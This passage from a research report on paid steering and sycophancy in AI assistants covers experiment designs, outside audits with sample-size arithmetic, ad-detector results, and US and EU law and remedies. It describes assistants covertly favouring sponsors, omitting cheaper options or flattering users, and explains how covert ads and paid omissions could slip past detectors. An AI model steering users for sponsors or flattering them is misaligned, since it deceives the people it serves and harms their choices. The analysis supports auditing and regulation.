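The company could measure how much each policy changes what users see by running a sample of real questions through every policy and showing the user only one reply. Milli and colleagues did something similar when they collected two versions of each person's Twitter feed. Because a model's replies vary between runs, each question would need many runs. Researchers could then count how often a policy adds a brand, omits the cheapest flight or ends with an unnecessary question.

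Studies must measure more than how much people use the assistant. For purchases, they should measure the price people paid compared with the best suitable offer, and whether people were still satisfied after the flight or hotel stay. For other questions, they should measure whether the problem was solved a week later and whether people's beliefs about it were accurate. Opinions and actions need separate measures because they were unrelated in the petition experiments. A final survey some months after the policies end should measure which effects remain.

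The experiment would need roughly 35,000 people to detect an effect of 0.03 SD, about what the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found for feeds. The same people could be used for both comparisons. Testing whether one factor changes the effect of the other by that much would take four times as many people, or 140,000. If a fifth of participants completed the final survey, the company would have to enrol 700,000, which is less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

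Control over the trial matters as much as its size. Meta's emergency changes altered the comparison group in the 2020 experiments, so the company providing the assistant would have to freeze each policy during the trial or publish every change. Outside researchers should hold the list of who is assigned to each policy and have the right to publish the results. Participants should consent, particularly if one of the policies steers them towards sponsors. Testing that policy would require only volunteers and randomly chosen sponsors, as in the book experiment, but participants would need to spend their own money.

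Like the feed experiments, this trial would not measure how people outside it respond, because a test on a small share of users gives hotels no reason to rewrite their websites. Introducing the policy country by country would capture some of that response, but would leave far fewer units to compare.

Outsiders could run a smaller version without the company's help. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to confirm that 89% of those who installed it had kept to their assigned feed. A similar extension could intercept an assistant's replies and, for a random half of consenting users, remove the closing questions or restore options that the reply had left out. The study could run for months and measure purchases and opinions, but the extension could change only the finished text, so the effects of training on the model would remain in both groups.

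## How can steering be detected, disclosed or forbidden?

Outsiders with enough accounts can detect some kinds of steering by asking an assistant the same question thousands of times and comparing the answers. Other kinds leave evidence only in company records, which regulators and courts can sometimes demand.

### Auditing answers from outside

An auditor could open a set of free accounts in one country, with identical settings and no memory of earlier chats, and switch advertisements on for a random half. The auditor would ask the same questions from every account at the same time of day, each in a new chat. For a question about family hotels in Lisbon, the auditor would record which hotels each reply names, which comes first, and whether the reply includes praise or a warning about any of them. Whoever codes the replies should not know which group they came from. OpenAI gives people fewer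 messages if they turn advertisements off, so the auditor should keep every account well below its message limit in case the service treats accounts differently near it.

Small effects require a lot of answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mentions of one hotel from 20% to 22%, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs this many answers in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ (0.22 − 0.20)² ≈ 6,500

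The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a rise to 30% would take only about 290 answers per group, while detecting a rise to 21% would take about 25,500. A few hundred queries can therefore expose a crude scheme but are too few to expose a subtle one.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If each account supplies 100 answers and those answers are even slightly correlated (0.01), the auditor needs about twice as many answers in total. Checking 50 brands at the 5% level would also produce two or three false alarms on average, so the auditor should name the suspected brand in advance or use a stricter threshold.

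Comparing accounts with and without advertisements does not detect influence that affects every account. To look for that influence, an auditor can compare answers before and after a brand's campaign starts. Suppose mentions of a hotel chain rise from 20% to 26%, while mentions of similar chains that bought no advertising rise from 20% to 24%. A model update may explain the four-point rise common to both, which leaves two points to attribute to the campaign. Even that difference could arise without steering, because a campaign can also generate press coverage that the assistant finds on the web.

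Counting brand mentions detects steering only when the sponsor wants its name mentioned. Qiu and Mei distinguish brand mentions from three less visible kinds of influence: framing the subject, directing the user's next action, and shaping preferences over time. If supplement makers paid for an assistant to suggest vitamin deficiencies to people who complain of tiredness, no brand would appear in the answer. An auditor would have to compare how often the assistant suggests a deficiency with how often it would without the payment. Detecting a change in preferences would require following the same users for months.

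### What needs inside access

The most useful internal records are dated copies of the system prompt, the training rewards, and the launch records, including the criteria for release. The prompts would show whether an instruction favoured a sponsor, and the rewards would show whether the company rewarded the model for purchases. The launch records would show whether staff had seen advertising income when they chose between versions.

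If an assistant searches the web, the auditor also needs the scores that determine which pages it retrieves. Qiu and Mei note that outsiders typically cannot get these scores, even though a biased score can produce a reply that looks entirely organic. An assistant that books travel may also choose between Expedia and Booking.com without telling the user, which hides any offers found only on the site it did not choose.

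### Software that spots advertisements in text

Unlike an audit, a detector examines one reply at a time and needs no comparison group. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on replies from search assistants such as Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Language models had inserted advertisements into some of the replies. The researchers trained the detectors on one set of advertisements, then had models rewrite those in the test set in four styles, either open or covert and either factual or emotional. They also repeated the test with newer models as the writers.

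| Detector | Advertisements found, original style | Advertisements found, covert factual style by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each token | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, using word lists | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| Support-vector machine, using averaged word meanings | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The change in style barely reduced the performance of the best detector, a small language model. The two simplest detectors, which would run most easily on a phone, missed about half or more of the covert advertisements. Open, emotional advertisements were the easiest to find, and most of the language-model detectors caught them more often than the kind they were trained on.

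These results are impressive, but the detectors' warnings would be less reliable in everyday use. Nearly a third of the test replies contained an advertisement, and the best detector wrongly flagged about ten of the 4,316 that didn't. If only one reply in 1,000 contained a hidden advertisement, that detector would catch about 99 of the 100 advertisements in 100,000 replies but wrongly flag about 230 clean replies, so only three in ten of its warnings would be right.

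All the advertisements were synthetic, and each was added to a finished answer. Auctioning individual tokens could spread a sponsor's influence through the whole text, and a sponsor could pay to have a rival omitted, which would leave no promotional text to flag. A detector also detects promotional wording rather than payment, and an assistant's unpaid recommendation of a hotel may use the same words that a sponsor would have bought.

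### The law in December 2026

No American or European law in force deals specifically with paid influence on an assistant's answers. Several general rules cover some of it, but they mostly don't cover flattery.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover an undisclosed paid answer? | Does it cover a flattering answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on deceptive practices | In force | Very probably | Only if the company misleads people about it |
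| US endorsement guides | In force, as guidance | Probably | No |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (US) | Bill | It would ban chatbot advertising to minors | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force; ChatGPT's extra duties apply by January 2027 | Partly | Indirectly, as a risk to wellbeing |
| EU ban on undisclosed paid ranking | In force | Probably, in answers to product searches | No |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | In force | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely |
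| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Probably | Possibly, where it affects spending |

#### The United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counts an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Failing to disclose a commission on a recommended flight fits that description well. In a close precedent, the FTC settled in 2020 with LendEDU, a financial comparison site it had accused of selling places in rankings advertised as objective.

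The ban also makes companies' promises partly enforceable. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers while telling users that it did not, that statement would be deceptive. The FTC (2026) applied the same principle in August to a case involving marketing technology rather than a chatbot. It finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an "Active Listening" AI service.

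The FTC's endorsement guides, which explain how it applies Section 5, call for endorsers to disclose payments that their audience would not expect. Since 2023 the guides have also covered endorsers that merely appear to be people or institutions. An assistant that recommends a hotel could count as such an endorser, though the FTC wrote the guides mainly with influencers and reviewers in mind.

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. On 1 July 2026 it went further and proposed a policy on chatbot answers. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that the policy targeted responses reflecting "ideological objectives", including those of companies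 that train chatbots to avoid discrimination. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC also warned companies that "alter or steer" answers to comply with laws in Colorado and other states.

The reasoning in the FTC's proposed policy statement would also apply to sponsored steering. According to Fentonmiller's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), the FTC argues that companies market assistants as helpful, so consumers expect the most accurate answers, and steering towards objectives they don't expect is probably deceptive. A hidden commission is a better example of such deception than the political cases the FTC chose. Fentonmiller objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court decisions protecting new media as free speech. The free speech objection is weaker for paid recommendations, because the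 First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. Comments on the proposal closed at the end of July, according to Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026). Even a final policy statement would only announce how the FTC interprets the law, and courts could disagree.

A narrower proposal in Congress, Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, would stop chatbots from showing advertisements to minors, according to Ji and colleagues. Markey has also asked seven AI companies what safeguards they apply to advertising. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires safety measures and, for minors, reminders to take a break. Legislators removed an earlier provision against rewards that encourage excessive engagement, so the law covers neither sponsored answers nor ordinary flattery.

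#### The European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT as one of these services, a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It can then be fined up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

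The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that it clearly includes the search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but that many conversations involve no web search. They argue that chat may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The scope matters for steering because a traveller could get a paid recommendation from either search or chat.

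Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), OpenAI will have to publish a repository of its advertisements, including who paid for them and when they ran. Auditors could use those dates for before-and-after tests. The company must also assess and reduce risks to consumer protection and mental wellbeing. Sycophancy could count as such a risk, but the DSA does not forbid flattering answers. If the service personalises its ranking, it must offer users an option not based on profiling. The DSA's basic rules on labelling advertisements and explaining rankings apply to "online platforms", a category separate from search engines, so it is less certain that they apply to ChatGPT.

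The designation helps researchers more than users, at least at first. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers can request data that is public on the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the group AlgorithmWatch is already using this access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Regulators can also require a company to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms, which should let them examine training rewards and launch criteria.

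The most direct European rule on paid answers is in EU consumer law, which since 2022 has prohibited traders from giving search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. The law defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them, and payment can include a higher commission. The rule would probably cover the fictional booking service in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, if a court accepted that a written reply to a flight request is a search result. It is harder to apply to a general chat in which the assistant mentions a brand unprompted.

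Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to decide, and the distortion causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Steering a user to a slightly more expensive hotel would not meet this threshold. A chatbot that pushed payday loans on people in serious debt might be banned, particularly as a separate ban covers exploiting someone's economic situation. Ordinary sycophancy does not meet the threshold either, but encouraging a user's delusions might.

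The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the Act would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposal would keep the existing list of prohibited practices, which contains the rule on paid ranking, and add rules on addictive design (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would also forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The addictive-design rules cover only commercial practices, so they might apply to a companion app that makes users feel guilty for cancelling, but probably not to an assistant that praises a bad poem.

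The proposal also covers AI agents that make purchases. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that users would choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds, or none. A disclosure duty is meant to stop an agent from becoming a "double agent" that serves someone else. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect people well enough when they deal with AI agents.

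### Which remedies would help?

Most proposed remedies work best on identifiable advertisements. Audits and a duty of loyalty could also address steering introduced through training, but they are harder to put into practice.

**Labels** are cheap and familiar, but they have had little effect on what people choose, and they can't be attached to a rival product the assistant leaves out or to a general slant in its answers. A labelling rule may still be worthwhile because it gives regulators a case they can win. Proving that a paid recommendation had no label is much easier than proving that it manipulated someone.

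**Separation of systems**, as OpenAI describes it for ChatGPT, blocks the easiest ways for payment to influence answers, and an inspector could verify it by tracing which services exchange data. It doesn't stop managers from releasing the version of a model that earns the most. A company could reduce that risk by keeping advertising figures away from the staff who train and choose models. Some influence would remain, since everyone in the company would still know that advertising brings in revenue.

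**Independent audits** could check whether that separation exists in practice, but the company holds the data and often pays the auditor, much as Meta funded the research on its own feeds. The DSA partly addresses this by requiring yearly audits under independence rules and by letting approved researchers pose their own questions. Companies can also object that audits would expose trade secrets and private conversations. Auditors could avoid most of that exposure by working on the company's premises with test questions instead of users' chats, though outsiders then couldn't fully check the findings.

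**A duty of loyalty** would go further than any of these, because it concerns what the developer is trying to achieve. Lange bases it on three features of the relationship: developers control matters important to users' welfare, users can't protect themselves from those decisions, and they come to rely on the developer over time. The relationship becomes fiduciary, like that between a trustee and a beneficiary, because the developer presents the assistant as acting for the user. A general assistant that someone has used for months and entrusted with personal details would qualify, but a tool used once is much less likely to.

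Loyalty is one of four duties in this account, alongside care, good faith and candour. It requires a developer with a conflict of interest to eliminate it, neutralise it or stop the activity. For a travel assistant, that could mean refusing commissions, hiding them from the system that makes the recommendation, or not recommending flights at all. The duty would also cover flattery that a developer trained into the model because it brought people back.

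Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against this idea in 2019, in response to an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as "information fiduciaries". They argued that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a business funded by advertising can't easily be loyal to the people whose attention it sells. They also feared that a vague duty would distract from reforms of the business model itself. Supporters can reply that duties to shareholders don't excuse a company from obeying the law, and that a strict duty of loyalty would itself restrict the business model. The vagueness is a more serious problem, because courts would have to decide whether a cheerful follow-up question served the user or the company. Lange also leaves aside cases where users' interests conflict with each other.

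**Advertisement-free plans** let people pay to avoid the issue. They are of least help to people who can't afford them, and subscribers would still get answers from a model that the company had tuned to suit advertisers. But a paid plan gives the company some income from outside advertising. It may also make the assistant more useful to people who would otherwise be reluctant to use personalisation. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said they would be less willing to use it once advertisements were introduced.

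**Bans for minors and sensitive topics** protect the people who could be harmed most, but a company has to work out who is a child and which conversations are sensitive, and this may require collecting more personal information. The Digital Fairness Act would ban advertising based on profiling that uses specially protected data, such as health data, or if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that someone is a minor. Traders would not have to process extra data to find out who is a minor. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog observes that this makes the ban narrower than it sounds. A stricter rule could require companies to leave out the advertisement whenever they are in doubt, though they would lose some income.

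Such bans are also unusually easy to check. An auditor can open accounts that state an age of 15, or ask about depression, and look for advertisements. If 3,000 test conversations contain none, the auditor can be 95% confident that advertisements appear in fewer than 0.1% of such conversations. The test would not show whether the answers favoured a sponsor. A ban that covered only visible advertisements could therefore push advertisers towards paying to influence the answers, which is harder to detect.
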